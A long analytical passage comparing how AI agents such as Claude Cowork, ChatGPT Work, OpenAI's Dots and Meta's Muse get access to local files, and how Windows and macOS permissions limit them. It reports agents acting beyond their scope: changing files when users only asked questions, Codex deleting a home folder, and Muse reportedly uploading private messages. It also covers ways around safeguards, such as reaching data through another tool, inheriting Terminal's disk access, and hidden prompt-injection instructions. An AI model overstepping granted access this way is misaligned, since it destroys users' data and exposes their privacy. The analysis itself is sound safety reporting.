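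Organisations can still choose whether to use cloud sessions in Cowork, but individual users no longer can. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, cloud sessions are off by default on Enterprise plans and on by default on Team plans, and an owner can change either setting. Anthropic directs individual users who want to run new tasks on their own computers to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. To move an existing task there, they download its data, unzip it, open the folder in Claude Code and type a command, which is the kind of work Cowork was meant to spare people.

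### What Manual, Auto and Skip control

Cowork has three approval modes. In Manual, Claude asks before it acts. In Auto, an automatic check reviews most actions, and Claude continues unless the check flags a problem. In Skip, Claude continues with no check. The new single message box offers only Auto and Manual.

Anthropic publishes detailed rules for the modes, but they apply to connectors, where each tool also has a permission setting of its own. As of 24 November 2026, the two settings combined like this:

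| Setting for the connector tool | Manual | Auto | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without the automatic check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Waits for the user | Runs unless the automatic check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Waits for the user | Waits for the user | Waits for the user |
| Blocked | Never runs | Never runs | Never runs |

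Someone in Manual may choose "Always allow" to stop repeated prompts for the same tool. They could easily miss that if they later switch to Auto, or Auto becomes their default, the tool will also skip the automatic check unless its connector marks it as destructive.

The "Always ask" setting, which was still rolling out to users in November, applies to only one tool, so Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking. If the user later chooses "Always allow" for the first tool, even from a phone, that choice overrides "Always ask".

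When the automatic check blocks something in Auto, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking about every step. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions. The evidence on prompts and automatic review addresses how often such checks fail.

The folder rule and the deletion prompt apply to files in every mode. Anthropic says Auto applies to connectors, plugins, browsers and "some Cowork actions like fetching websites", but doesn't say whether moving, renaming or overwriting a file gets a check. Its description of Manual is just as general, so a user about to have 340 files sorted can't tell from it whether Manual will produce 340 prompts, one or none.

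Overwriting is the most important risk here. If Claude replaces a contract with a worse version, the old text is lost unless there is a backup, even though Claude hasn't deleted a file. Anthropic recommends keeping backups, giving Claude a dedicated working folder, and switching to Manual when a task involves sensitive files or a mistake would be hard to undo.

The same guide gives personal files as an example of content a user can normally trust, unlike outside material that might contain a prompt injection. The Downloads folder doesn't fit well into either category because it is a personal folder, but other people wrote most of the files in it.

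### A default that asks less often

At launch in January, Anthropic told users that Claude would ask "before taking any significant actions". In July it went further, writing of Cowork on phones and the web, "Nothing ships until you've reviewed and approved it." *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (Nolan, 2026) reported that asking was still the default on the day of the merger. Nine days later, *Cowork and chat become one Claude* (Vonk, 2026) listed Manual as the default everywhere in the new version.

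By 24 November, Anthropic's help page described Auto as "rolling out as the default on Pro, Max, Ultra, and Team plans". Manual remained the default on Enterprise plans, except in the Cowork side panel for the Chrome browser, where new tasks already started in Auto. Administrators of Team and Enterprise plans can remove Auto or stop new tasks from starting in it.

The product page reflected the change by 2 December. Under the heading "Claude asks before acting", Anthropic told users to "enable permissions settings" so that Claude would show its plan and wait for approval. In January, users could expect this without enabling anything.

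People who last chose Manual keep it for new conversations in that browser or app. The new default therefore applies to people who have never changed the setting, who are probably most users of a zero-configuration product and the least likely to know that the mode exists. Enterprise users, who usually have an IT department, now get the more cautious default, while home users get the one that interrupts less.

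Auto has some merit because a person who approves forty prompts in a row has probably stopped reading them, and Auto, unlike Skip, puts some review in front of most actions. Anthropic says that before making Auto the default in Claude Code, it tested the mode internally and with outside specialists who tried to break it, and that it used the findings across its products. Beyond Cowork, Auto was also on by default in Anthropic's Claude Science by October, wherever it was available.

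### Who decides that a message is a task

Vonk calls the merger a sensible fix for a real problem, but argues that it only moves the choice between answer and task from the user to the model that carries out the work. A router of that kind "has no independent view on whether it routed correctly". Vonk adds that switching to Cowork used to give people a moment to think about how much they were asking for, whereas now half an hour of work can begin without that pause.

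Anthropic's reason is believable because the company had published guidance on choosing between the two modes, which it would hardly have needed if the choice were obvious. But as Vonk points out, the announcement has no figures on how many people used Cowork or how often they started a task in the wrong place. Nobody outside the company can say how big the problem was, or whether the model chooses better than users did.

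Starting work when the user wanted an answer is a much worse mistake than answering when the user wanted work done. An unwanted answer only means the user has to write one more message, while unwanted work may change files and uses more of the subscription's allowance. Nolan cites a Stanford study in which agentic coding tasks used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) as simple chat. Tidying a folder unasked would presumably use far fewer. Lim and Neo tested three models from other companies, and all three sometimes changed files when the simulated user had only asked questions.

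According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, when Claude works in the browser in Auto, a separate check compares consequential actions with what the user originally asked for. This answers part of Vonk's objection, since something other than the working model reviews the action. The check helps much less when Claude misreads a question, because it has only the same words to interpret. If a user types "Can you sort my downloads by date?" and wants instructions, moving the files still matches the request. The dangers Anthropic names for Auto in general are data theft and prompt injection, which are different problems from misreading a question.

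A permission prompt handles this case better, because the person answering it knows what they meant. The folder rule helps in the same way. If the user hasn't connected Downloads, Claude has to ask for access, and the request shows the user that Claude has mistaken their question for a task.

This makes Vonk's objection stronger now than in September. Vonk described the permission setting as the one place where users still had control, approved of Manual as the default, and worried that people would switch to Auto once and forget that they had. Auto is now the default, so they don't even have to switch. A wrong guess about local files still poses little risk to someone with no connected folders, but the objection seems right to me for someone who connected Downloads months ago and has never opened the mode menu.

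The old choice covered both which tools a job needs and whether the user wants anything changed. Claude can often choose the tools better than the user can, and having to choose them seems to be what frustrated people. But only the user knows whether they want anything changed. Anthropic could have let Claude choose the tools while giving users a simple way to rule out changes. According to Anthropic, administrators can already mark a folder as read-only in Cowork at companies that run Claude Desktop through another provider. The help pages for consumers describe a connected folder as one that Claude can both read and write.

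## ChatGPT Work: a workspace boundary and an alarmed Mac user

Claude's file tools can read and write only in the folders a user has connected. ChatGPT Work is OpenAI's agent for people who don't program. When it runs on the user's computer, it can change files in its workspace folder without asking, but by default it can apparently read files almost anywhere on the disk. In July 2026 a Mac user unexpectedly saw some of what the app could access and took this for a breach of the Mac's privacy protections.

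### A new program with the old name

OpenAI released Work on 9 July 2026, along with a desktop app for Windows and Mac that combined Chat for conversation, Work for longer tasks and Codex for programming. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), more than 5 million people were using Codex every week by then, and over 1 million used it for work outside software development. Work offers these users much the same agent in a plainer form, and *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) describes its local mode as "essentially Codex" without the traces of code that would scare off a non-developer.

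The new app was the Codex app, renamed and extended. OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* explains that people with Codex updated it as usual, and it became ChatGPT. People with the older ChatGPT app got a prompt to download the new one. If they kept both, the old app was renamed ChatGPT Classic. Nobody had to switch at launch, and Classic kept receiving fixes. But anyone who followed the prompt went from a chat program to one with the same name that could also run commands on their computer.

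In Chat, the user still gets a conversation. In Work or Codex, the model can request a command such as "ls", which lists the files in a folder, and the app runs it on the user's computer. Users couldn't always tell which part of the app they were in. In *macOS app does not show chat history or Projects*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user reported that the new app opened into Codex and offered Chat only as a floating window with no history. Another post, *ChatGPT App Was a Step in the Wrong Direction*, describes ChatGPT suggesting partway through a conversation that Work would be a better place for it. The user agreed and was moved to a new chat without the earlier context. These are single complaints, but both users wanted to chat and ended up in the agent's part of the app.

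According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, as of 1 December 2026 users of the desktop app still chose ChatGPT or Codex from a menu, and within ChatGPT they used a toggle to choose Chat or Work. Shlok reported in August that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had confirmed that Chat and Work would merge by the end of the year. If they do, Vonk's worry about Claude, that the model doing the work also decides whether the user wanted work done, would apply to ChatGPT too.

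### Three modes, one boundary

OpenAI's approval modes depend on the workspace. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, set them out as follows in early September 2026:

| Mode | Edits and routine commands in the workspace | Going online or beyond the workspace | Available from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Run | Waits for the user | Yes |
| Approve for me (called Auto-review in settings) | Run | Goes to an automatic check | No |
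| Full access | Run | Runs | No |

OpenAI recommends Ask for approval for most tasks. To use either of the other two modes, the user must first enable it in the app's general settings. This adds the mode to the permissions menu but doesn't select it or change existing chats. Someone who never opens the settings therefore stays on Ask for approval. Anthropic, by contrast, was moving its home users towards Auto as the default in November.

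Switching from "Ask for approval" to "Approve for me" changes only who decides whether the agent can leave the sandbox, so the workspace stays the same size. "Full access" removes the boundary, letting the agent edit any file on the computer and use the network without approval. The settings page includes a warning that this significantly increases the risk of data loss or leaks.

In May 2026, before the apps merged, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described how the automatic check judges a request. The reviewing model checks for attempts to send private data out, search for passwords, weaken the computer's security or destroy something. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions and refuses critical ones. A high-risk action goes ahead only if the user has authorised it clearly enough and no rule forbids it. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

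Actions the sandbox already allows run without this extra review. *Permissions*, OpenAI's documentation from July 2026, states that write access to a folder includes creating, renaming and deleting files there. So if a user opens Downloads as the workspace and types "clean up", the agent may delete files without a prompt in any of the three modes. Cowork is stricter here because of its deletion prompt. OpenAI has a similar rule for connected services, which always requires approval for tools their developers have marked as destructive.

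The difference probably comes from Codex's origins. Programmers usually keep their projects under version control, which stores earlier versions of each file, so they can often undo a bad edit or deletion. Hardly anyone keeps their Downloads folder under it. In May, Codex recommended its editing mode for folders under version control and read-only access for all others. By September, OpenAI was telling desktop app users to start most tasks in a mode that can edit files.

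### The workspace when the user never picks a folder

Users usually set the workspace by opening a folder. OpenAI's May 2026 guide, *Codex app*, had users choose a project folder before their first message, though it said they could also ask about their "computer in general". They could also skip the folder, since a thread can belong to a project or stand on its own, according to OpenAI's *Working with Codex* (2026).

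Even a chat without a project needs somewhere to put files. In July a Mac user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Codex Desktop should not automatically create date-based folders in Documents*, that the app had begun creating a new folder for each such chat inside Documents, under "Codex" and the day's date. The user had kept Codex's output in a separate folder, away from personal documents, so that backups were predictable, and the app was now mixing the two. This is one person's account of Codex, but Work's local mode runs on the same software and may well do the same.

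An empty new folder is a safe workspace because it contains nothing the agent could damage. If the user starts a chat there and types "Organize my Downloads folder by type and date," the agent can draw up a plan but has to ask before moving anything, because Downloads is outside the workspace. If the user had opened Downloads first, the agent could make 340 moves without asking in response to the same request. A user who doesn't know about workspaces could easily find the app overcautious in the first case and reckless in the second.

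### What the agent can read outside it

The workspace limits writing much more than reading. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains that Codex can by default "read files almost anywhere and write files within your workspace", with no internet access unless the user allows it. OpenAI's permissions page covers ChatGPT's desktop app and Codex together, so Work presumably has the same default. In the terms used for Claude, the granted scope is one folder for changing files and most of the disk for reading them.

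OpenAI's work on Windows shows that it chose this deliberately. On a Mac, the sandbox uses a tool built into the system. Windows had nothing suitable, so Wiesen and his colleagues built their own. The setup program creates separate Windows accounts, and the agent's commands run under one of them. Windows lets a command change a file only if both the account and an extra identity that OpenAI created for the sandbox have permission. That identity can write only in the workspace and any other folders the user has listed. A firewall rule blocks outgoing traffic from the account meant to stay offline.

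Windows doesn't normally let one account read another user's personal folders, so the setup program gives the new accounts read access to the user's profile folder, which normally contains Documents, Downloads and Pictures. OpenAI could have skipped this step and left those folders unreadable, but Wiesen says that even simple file reads would then often have failed.

For programmers this is a reasonable trade-off. Their tools and settings are scattered across the computer, and before the sandbox existed, Windows users had to approve nearly every command, including reads, or switch on full access. It is worse for someone who wants a folder of invoices added up. The task needs only that folder, but the agent can also read the medical letters in the next one. OpenAI advises users of Work to "grant access only to the files the task needs", but opening a small folder limits only what the agent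 can change.

The sandbox blocks the agent's commands from going online without approval, which keeps them from sending files to a stranger. The files' contents can still leave the computer, because the model, like Claude, runs on its developer's servers.

A user can block access to folders, but only by doing some of the configuration that the product was supposed to make unnecessary. The July documentation describes permission profiles, then still in beta, which users write in a settings file. One line can deny read and write access to Documents, and a second can allow access to a single folder inside it.

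### The July complaint

On 14 July, five days after the launch, *ChatGPT's Mac App Update Made The AI Agent Provide An Entire List* (Sohail, 2026) reported a complaint from a Reddit user called Secret_Consequence48. The whole account comes from that one user. After an update to the Mac app, the user found the chat layout and project history "completely messed up" and asked ChatGPT where the missing projects were. ChatGPT replied with an exact path on the user's disk. It also showed local files, including ones the Mac normally hides.

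The app did not have Full Disk Access, the macOS permission that gives an app access to nearly all of a user's data. The user concluded that ChatGPT was bypassing the Mac's security and indexing files on its own.

Other Reddit users disagreed. UnfoldedHeart replied that any Mac app can see such paths unless it runs in a sandbox, that macOS has special permissions for certain folders such as Documents, and that programs like Firefox keep their settings in the user's profile folder. Another user, fivetoedslothbear, said that OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT with something else, and that if the top left of the window showed Codex or Work, the app was running commands, "just like doing an ls in Terminal".

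The replies convincingly dispute the supposed bypass. Full Disk Access protects particular kinds of data, and an app without it can still see much of the disk. macOS has separate rules for folders such as Documents, and Apple changed those rules in October. The list of files also doesn't show that ChatGPT had been indexing anything, or building a stored catalogue in advance, because a single command run after the user asked the question could have produced the same list. Read access, as OpenAI's documentation defines it, includes listing a folder, so the agent would have had no reason to ask first.

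Still, the replies establish only that macOS allowed the access, not that the user had any reason to expect it. The user had asked about missing projects, which people using the old ChatGPT would have looked for in their online account. ChatGPT now interpreted the request as covering the disk instead, although nothing in the request referred to it.

The comparison with Firefox also leaves out privacy. When an agent lists a folder, the file names go to a model on the company's servers, and the names alone can reveal a diagnosis or a divorce. A browser doesn't need to send a list of the user's other files anywhere to read its settings from the profile folder.

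OpenAI's wording in the app made the misunderstanding more likely. The settings page reads, "By default, ChatGPT can read and edit files in its workspace," followed by a note that ChatGPT can ask for more access when needed. This is accurate about the workspace but doesn't mention the rest of the disk, and most people would take it to mean that ChatGPT has to ask before it reads anything else. Sohail cites the same wording to reassure readers, and a reviewer at TechFinitive, a technology site, also took it as a limit on reading. Two technology journalists misread the wording, so it is understandable that the Reddit user didn't know the rule.

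Sohail advised anyone who sees suspicious behaviour to report it to OpenAI and Apple, but quoted no statement from either company. OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the complaint. A short notice on the new app's first launch that Work and Codex can look through files on the computer would probably have prevented the alarm.

### A reviewer hands over the mouse

TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes a test on a Mac the same month. The reviewer left the permission mode at its default but turned on a separate setting that lets ChatGPT control any app. OpenAI warns that when ChatGPT clicks and types in apps, it can change things outside the project's workspace, and tells users to keep such tasks narrow.

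ChatGPT found a playlist in Spotify and searched the Mac App Store. It took two and a half minutes to open an A3 page in the design program InDesign, which the reviewer thought was slower than any half-competent person would be. It then needed only ten minutes to design an editable cover for an invented fashion magazine, a job the reviewer said would stretch a human designer.

In the test closest to ordinary file work, the reviewer started with a folder containing a sales spreadsheet and an annual report for a made-up company, and asked for a presentation in Keynote, Apple's slide program. ChatGPT used both documents to produce the presentation, but it seemed to build the slides itself and use Keynote only to convert them. It asked for permission "to an almost irritating level" before writing new files, editing them and opening apps. macOS also showed its own prompt before letting ChatGPT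 control Keynote.

ChatGPT asked for approval more often than OpenAI's documentation would suggest, since edits inside the workspace need no approval. The reviewer may have pointed ChatGPT to the folder without opening it as the workspace, or the prompts may have come from computer use. Guinness (2026), in *What is ChatGPT Work?*, also found the prompts very annoying but worth having.

TechFinitive concluded that full access wasn't worth the risk even on a computer with no personal data, partly because Codex had recently deleted a home folder in that mode. The reviewer would allow control of any app for a single job, with the default prompts on, and switch it off afterwards. This is sensible advice, but users would have to change a setting before and after each job, and most of them chose the product to avoid doing that.

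### Two products called Work

At launch, Work could use local files and apps in the desktop app with the user's permission. On the web and on phones, it ran on OpenAI's servers and couldn't open files on the user's computer. Work chats from the web didn't appear in the desktop app, and desktop threads stayed on the user's computer.

OpenAI explained this in a help page. Within two days of the launch, Willison (2026) and Gruber (2026), who writes about Apple, had both quoted it. Willison described the passage as OpenAI "trying (unsuccessfully) to clarify ChatGPT Work". When he introduced his own long explanation on 30 August, Willison (2026) still called Work "an extraordinarily confusing and very powerful product".

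The two versions had the same name and took the same kind of request. A user could get a folder on their laptop tidied by typing "sort my screenshots" there, but not by typing it on their phone. A report they started on the phone also didn't appear in the laptop app when they went to finish it.

OpenAI soon fixed part of this. By August, according to Shlok, the desktop app let users choose whether to run each new task locally or in the cloud. Cloud tasks appeared on every device, but local tasks didn't, and they couldn't be moved to the cloud. As of 1 December, cloud chats still synced across the web, phones and the desktop app, and Work on the web and phones still couldn't directly open files on the user's computer.

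The cloud version protects the user's originals because it works on copies, which it keeps in a separate folder for each task on a computer that OpenAI runs. Shlok found that an uploaded file exists there twice, once in the task's folder and once in the user's ChatGPT library, and that the two copies don't update each other. If a second task changes the library copy, the first task carries on with the old one. The user may end up with two different versions of a contract, for example, without being warned.

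Running a task locally doesn't keep it private. OpenAI states that messages and the task's context may be stored in the cloud "even when work runs locally". The launch promise that local files "remain on that computer" was about where the files are kept, but users could easily think it also covered what the agent had read in them.

Guinness, writing for Zapier, a company that sells connections between apps, recommended that most people start with the web version because it can't damage their computer. But at launch, people on the Free plan could use Work only in the desktop app, which could change files on their disks. OpenAI offered the desktop version on every plan but limited Work on the web and phones to paid plans, and its help page still listed that limit in December.

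OpenAI has kept a local mode, whereas Anthropic removed its own for individual users' new Cowork tasks in October. OpenAI's users have to understand one more choice, but they can tell from it whether the agent can access their disk.

### Dots: a personal agent that starts with no files

In late September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents in the ChatGPT app that keep working in the cloud. Each has its own virtual Linux computer and, with permission, can use the services a user has connected to ChatGPT.

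A new Dot can't see the files or apps on the user's own computer. In *OpenAI’s Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes how it asks for more access when a task needs it, at a pace that felt natural and let him get comfortable with each step. Other zero-configuration products are also set up piecemeal, but a Dot starts with almost no access, whereas local Work starts with most of the disk readable.

The user can then give the Dot access to a Mac, which it uses alongside its cloud computer while the ChatGPT app is open there. The access Voorhees describes covers the whole computer, whereas a Cowork user connects a single folder. Users of other products may also have come to rely on tasks started from a phone being unable to reach local files. ChatGPT Work can't open local files from a phone, and as of 20 November neither could a Cowork task started on one. A Dot's conversation is the same on every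 device, so a message typed on a phone can lead to changes on a Mac at home.

A Dot can connect to only one Mac at a time, and the user has to give permission from that Mac. Voorhees found this tiresome, because he keeps two Mac minis running scripts and has to log in to one remotely before his Dot can use it. For most people the permission step is a useful safeguard, because someone who gets hold of an unlocked phone can't use it to connect the Dot to a computer the owner never authorised. They could still use the Dot to access a Mac that is already connected.

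## Windows and macOS: the operating system as gatekeeper

Anthropic and OpenAI decide how their apps limit an agent, and they can change those limits in an update. Windows and macOS can also limit the app itself. If macOS denies ChatGPT access to Documents, the agent can't read the files there, even if the app's own permission check has a bug. This applies whether the agent tries to open the folder because the user's tax documents are likely to be there or because of an instruction hidden in a PDF.

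The operating system has no information about the user's task. A program's attempt to list a folder looks the same whether the user asked for one letter or an inventory of the whole disk. Windows and macOS can therefore protect locations such as Documents, but they can't identify which files there the user meant.

### Windows: an account for the agent

An ordinary Windows desktop program runs under the user's account, so it can normally open any file the user can. Microsoft plans to give each AI agent its own account.

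Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the agent workspace, a contained space where an agent works in the background. The workspace runs in a separate Windows session, as if a second person had logged in, so the agent can click and type in apps without taking over the user's screen. Windows can keep an agent out of a user's files with the same access rules that keep other people who share the computer out. Each agent has its own permissions, which appear in a folder's access control settings.

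Microsoft considers this more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine. The page lists one side effect as a known issue. A user who tries to shut down while Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, is still working may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC."

Microsoft built the workspace for agents such as Copilot Actions, an experimental feature that can organise files or send emails. Microsoft offered both to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows. The workspace is off until an administrator turns on "Experimental agentic features" in the settings, which apply to everyone who uses the computer.

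Inside the workspace, the agent has only limited access to the user's profile directory, where Windows keeps their files. It can get access to six known folders there: Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos.

The settings for the six known folders don't cover folders that every logged-in account can open, such as the public user profile. Agent accounts can open these too. Someone who puts a tax return in a public folder so that their spouse can print it also makes it available to any agent in the workspace.

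OpenAI's sandbox for Codex also uses separate Windows accounts, but OpenAI lets those accounts read the user's profile folder. So the same Windows mechanism can keep an agent out of most personal files or let it read nearly all of them, depending on who configures it.

### From automatic access to a prompt

Microsoft first published the support page on 16 October 2025. In its early wording, Microsoft wrote that agents "typically get access to known folders or specific shared folders". It did not mention a prompt, and said that instructions for turning the feature on would follow.

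The version of 5 December 2025 keeps that sentence and adds two rules that don't fit together well. The first is that Windows grants read and write access to the six folders when the experimental setting is on, and that a user who wants to limit this should turn the setting off. The second applies to preview builds numbered 26100.7344 and above. In those builds, Windows asks the user for consent by default when an agent requests files in the six folders. Each agent also gets a settings page with three choices:

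- With "Allow always", the agent can use the folders whenever it needs to.
- With "Ask every time", Windows shows a prompt when the agent needs them.
- With "Never allow", Windows refuses.

The revision could be read as a clarification. One of the page's stated goals is that users approve all requests for their data, and its statement that apps can "request and get access" might always have implied that the user would be asked. Microsoft's note on the December update mentions no change of policy, only support for agent connectors, which link agents to other programs.

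I think Microsoft changed the design. It tied the prompt to a build number and left the older rule on the page, apparently for earlier builds. Under that rule, an administrator used a single switch to give every agent in the workspace access to six folders, and could remove that access only by turning off the whole feature. Now the user decides for each agent when it requests files.

Users can decide separately for each agent, but they still have to allow or deny access to all six folders together. To let Copilot sort Downloads, they also have to let it read and change Documents and Pictures. Permanent access to six folders is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement on the same page that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". The "Ask every time" option seems closer to that standard, but Microsoft doesn't explain whether one approval covers a file, a task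 or the rest of the session.

In June 2026, Microsoft still described the setting as a preview, and the typical Windows user couldn't rely on the prompt. An agent that runs outside the workspace, as an ordinary desktop program, doesn't trigger the prompt, so the user depends on whatever boundary the AI company has built.

### How a Mac app comes to ask about Documents

Macs have had folder prompts since 2019. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* states that since macOS 10.15, released that year, apps have needed the user's consent to access files in Desktop, Documents, Downloads, iCloud Drive and network volumes.

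Howard Oakley, who writes about the inner workings of Macs, built a small app to watch this happen. In Oakley's *Privacy: Files & Folders or Full Disk Access?* (2026), the app tries to list the Documents folder on macOS 26.4 and then open a text file in it, while the system log records each step:

1. The app tries to list the folder. macOS holds the attempt and passes it to its privacy system, called Transparency, Consent and Control, or TCC.
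2. TCC works out which app is responsible for the attempt.
3. It checks whether that app has Full Disk Access. If so, the attempt succeeds.
4. If not, it looks for an earlier decision about this app and this folder. After a yes, the attempt succeeds. After a no, it fails without a prompt.
5. If there is no earlier decision, macOS shows a dialog and stores the answer.

The dialog appears the first time an agent tries to open the Documents folder, often in the middle of a task. It covers one app's access to one folder. A developer can add a sentence explaining why the app needs access, but writes it when building the app, so it can't describe the user's current request. The user sees the same dialog after typing "find my tax documents" as after typing "delete my old letters".

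The check applies to file names as well as contents, so an app can't list Documents before the user has agreed. But it covers only certain places. Oakley's *Privacy: protected folders* (2026) adds removable drives, other companies' cloud storage and Time Machine backups to Apple's list, and notes that there seems to be no complete official list. Elsewhere in the home folder, ordinary file permissions normally apply, and they let most apps read what the user can read. If someone keeps a Taxes folder next to Documents instead of inside it, an app that doesn't run in Apple's sandbox can probably list it without asking. The paths that alarmed the ChatGPT user in July may have come from places like this.

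macOS does guard some other data, including Mail, Messages and the private folders of sandboxed apps. macOS 27, also called Golden Gate, seems to have extended this to a few apps outside the sandbox. Michael Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, reproduces a report from someone who suddenly couldn't open Firefox's profile folder from Terminal, the Mac's command-line app. (Tsai is a Mac developer, and a different Tsai from the one who co-wrote the paper on Conseca.)

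Oakley's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) explained that macOS should also ask before an app saves a file to a protected folder. But in his 2026 tests, an app without permission to read Documents could still save new files there, as long as the user's account could. TCC exists to protect privacy, and saving a new file reveals nothing. However, this means the Mac's prompts offer little protection against clutter from an agent that creates folders and reports. The user who complained that Codex kept creating dated folders in Documents couldn't have relied on macOS to stop it.

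### Picking a folder, and running a command

macOS shows no folder prompt when the user picks a file in the "Open" dialog, drags it onto an app or double-clicks it. Oakley's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) distinguishes consent, which the user gives in answer to a prompt, from intent, which the user expresses by choosing the file. Intent is the same principle that Roesner and colleagues proposed in 2012. As Oakley points out, it doesn't suit a search tool, because nobody can express intent for every file in Documents.

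Choosing a whole folder in the dialog gets round this, and the permission can last much longer than people expect. Tsai, in *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access*, had assumed that it ended when the app quit, but according to Oakley, it persists until the user types a reset command and restarts the Mac. As Tsai's title indicates, the privacy settings page doesn't list the permission. Someone who once picked Documents for an AI app could therefore check the settings later, find no entry, and wrongly conclude that the app had no access.

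Commands have no window to show a prompt in, so macOS traces each one back to the app that started it. If ChatGPT's agent runs "ls" on Documents, TCC normally applies ChatGPT's permissions, and the prompt appears in ChatGPT's name. The same usually applies to a helper program that the agent starts, so the agent can't get around a refusal by writing a script.

The same rule can also give an agent more access than anyone intended. If the user starts an agent from Terminal, as programmers often do, the responsible app is Terminal. Many people have given Terminal Full Disk Access for some unrelated job, and every command that runs in it then has that access. Oakley advises against leaving that access on for longer than necessary, because attackers trick people into pasting malicious commands into Terminal. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction would create much the same risk.

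### What Full Disk Access adds

Full Disk Access replaces the separate folder decisions with one. An app that has it can read Desktop, Documents and Downloads without a prompt, as well as Mail, Messages and browsing history. It also overrides an earlier refusal. Oakley tested this by turning off his app's access to Documents and then giving it Full Disk Access, after which the app could read Documents again. Full Disk Access doesn't override ordinary file permissions, so the app still can't open another user's private files.

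Apple intended Full Disk Access mainly for backup programs, which have to copy everything. Other developers need it too, often to read much less. *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026) gives the example of Tsai's own email filter, SpamSieve, which has to read the user's mail but doesn't need their messages or browsing history. Until macOS 27.3, Apple gave him no way to request access only to the mail.

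An app can't turn on Full Disk Access or show the standard macOS prompt for it. It can only open the right page of System Settings and tell the user what to click. The downside, Tsai argues, is that users get their explanation from the app requesting access, and so many harmless apps give the same instructions that following them has become normal.

iPhones may have taught people the wrong lesson as well. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, points out that an iPhone user can agree to everything an app asks for and the app still can't read their email or iMessages. A Mac user who agrees to everything hands over almost the whole disk. Gruber thinks that many people click OK on a Mac because they assume Apple wouldn't offer them anything truly dangerous. That seems plausible, though he had no figures and asked Apple's shop staff to tell him whether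 such complaints were rising.

### Muse and the Messages database

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in September 2026. Jason Aten, writing for *Inc.*, then reported that Muse had accessed and uploaded his private messages from Apple's Messages app without permission. In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) tried to reconstruct what had happened but was still confused by Aten's description.

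According to Meta's Andy Stone, Muse can read Messages only if the user has both given it Full Disk Access and turned on a Messages connector in Muse itself. Aten wrote that he had explicitly declined to connect Messages but later found it enabled in Muse's settings. In a second article, he seemed to imply that Muse could still read his messages after he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again.

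Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer, installed Muse in a virtual machine and recorded its first run. Muse opened the Full Disk Access page, where only the user could turn the permission on. Johnson wrote that reading the Messages database without this permission would have required a previously unknown security hole in macOS. He concluded that Aten must have granted access at some point. Tsai agreed, more gently, that Aten either didn't remember granting it or didn't understand what he was doing.

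Johnson's argument is convincing about the database, and there are ordinary explanations for the part that puzzled Heer. According to Oakley's 2025 guide, a change to Full Disk Access takes effect only after the app has quit and reopened. If Aten turned the switch off while Muse was running, Muse could have kept its access for a while. Or Muse could have already uploaded the messages and no longer needed the Mac's copy. Neither explanation requires a flaw in macOS, but nobody has shown whether either one applies.

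Muse may also have gained access through notifications. ClawBeat's *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent May Be the Creepiest Ever Released* (2026), a summary of a *Futurism* article, attributes the access to Muse monitoring notifications and mentions that Meta's David Singleton tried to clarify how this worked. That account is second-hand and doesn't match Stone's, but a notification can show the text of a message, so an app that reads notifications might not need the database. In November, Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, reported that Muse had reminded a Meta employee, on her personal phone, to answer a message her sister had sent on the encrypted service Signal. Full Disk Access on a Mac is one possible explanation for that reminder, but there are others.

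Johnson's test also doesn't explain the connector. If Aten declined it and Muse turned it on anyway, Meta's own control failed, and only a switch in System Settings still protected his messages. He may not have understood what that switch meant.

### What Apple changed

On 2 October 2026, Apple told developers that some of them were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding. It added that the risk would grow as AI agents became more capable. In future, users would have to take very explicit action to give an app this access, according to the post, which Gruber and Heer both reproduce.

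Apple's post didn't name any app. Heer took it as a response to Aten's report, while Gruber listed several likely causes: Muse, Grok Bot, Claude, Dots "and the rest". The July complaint about ChatGPT's Mac app is less likely to have prompted the post. That app didn't have Full Disk Access, so a stricter procedure for granting it wouldn't have changed what the user saw.

The details came with the second test version of macOS 27.3 on 16 November. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the new procedure. The user must click a plus button and find the app on the disk, because Apple has removed the option to drag its icon into the list. The default button is then "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the protected folders the user selects. To grant full access, the user must instead click "Bypass System Protections", click a separate red OK button for each type of data, click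 "Turn On Full Disk Access", enter their password and confirm once more. The app's entry in the settings then permanently shows a red stop sign.

Apple also changed the rules for apps that control other apps. These rules matter for agents that use the mouse and the screen, because an agent that can't read Mail's files could still open Mail and read the messages there. By Apple's description, a single switch in macOS 27.2 let an app send email, record the screen and "control any app on your Mac" (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). macOS 27.3 separates assistive technology from everything else, and lets the user allow an automation tool to control Mail, for example, but not Messages. Users can also require an app to ask each time (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*). A new menu bar reminder that testers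 couldn't dismiss had already irritated some of them.

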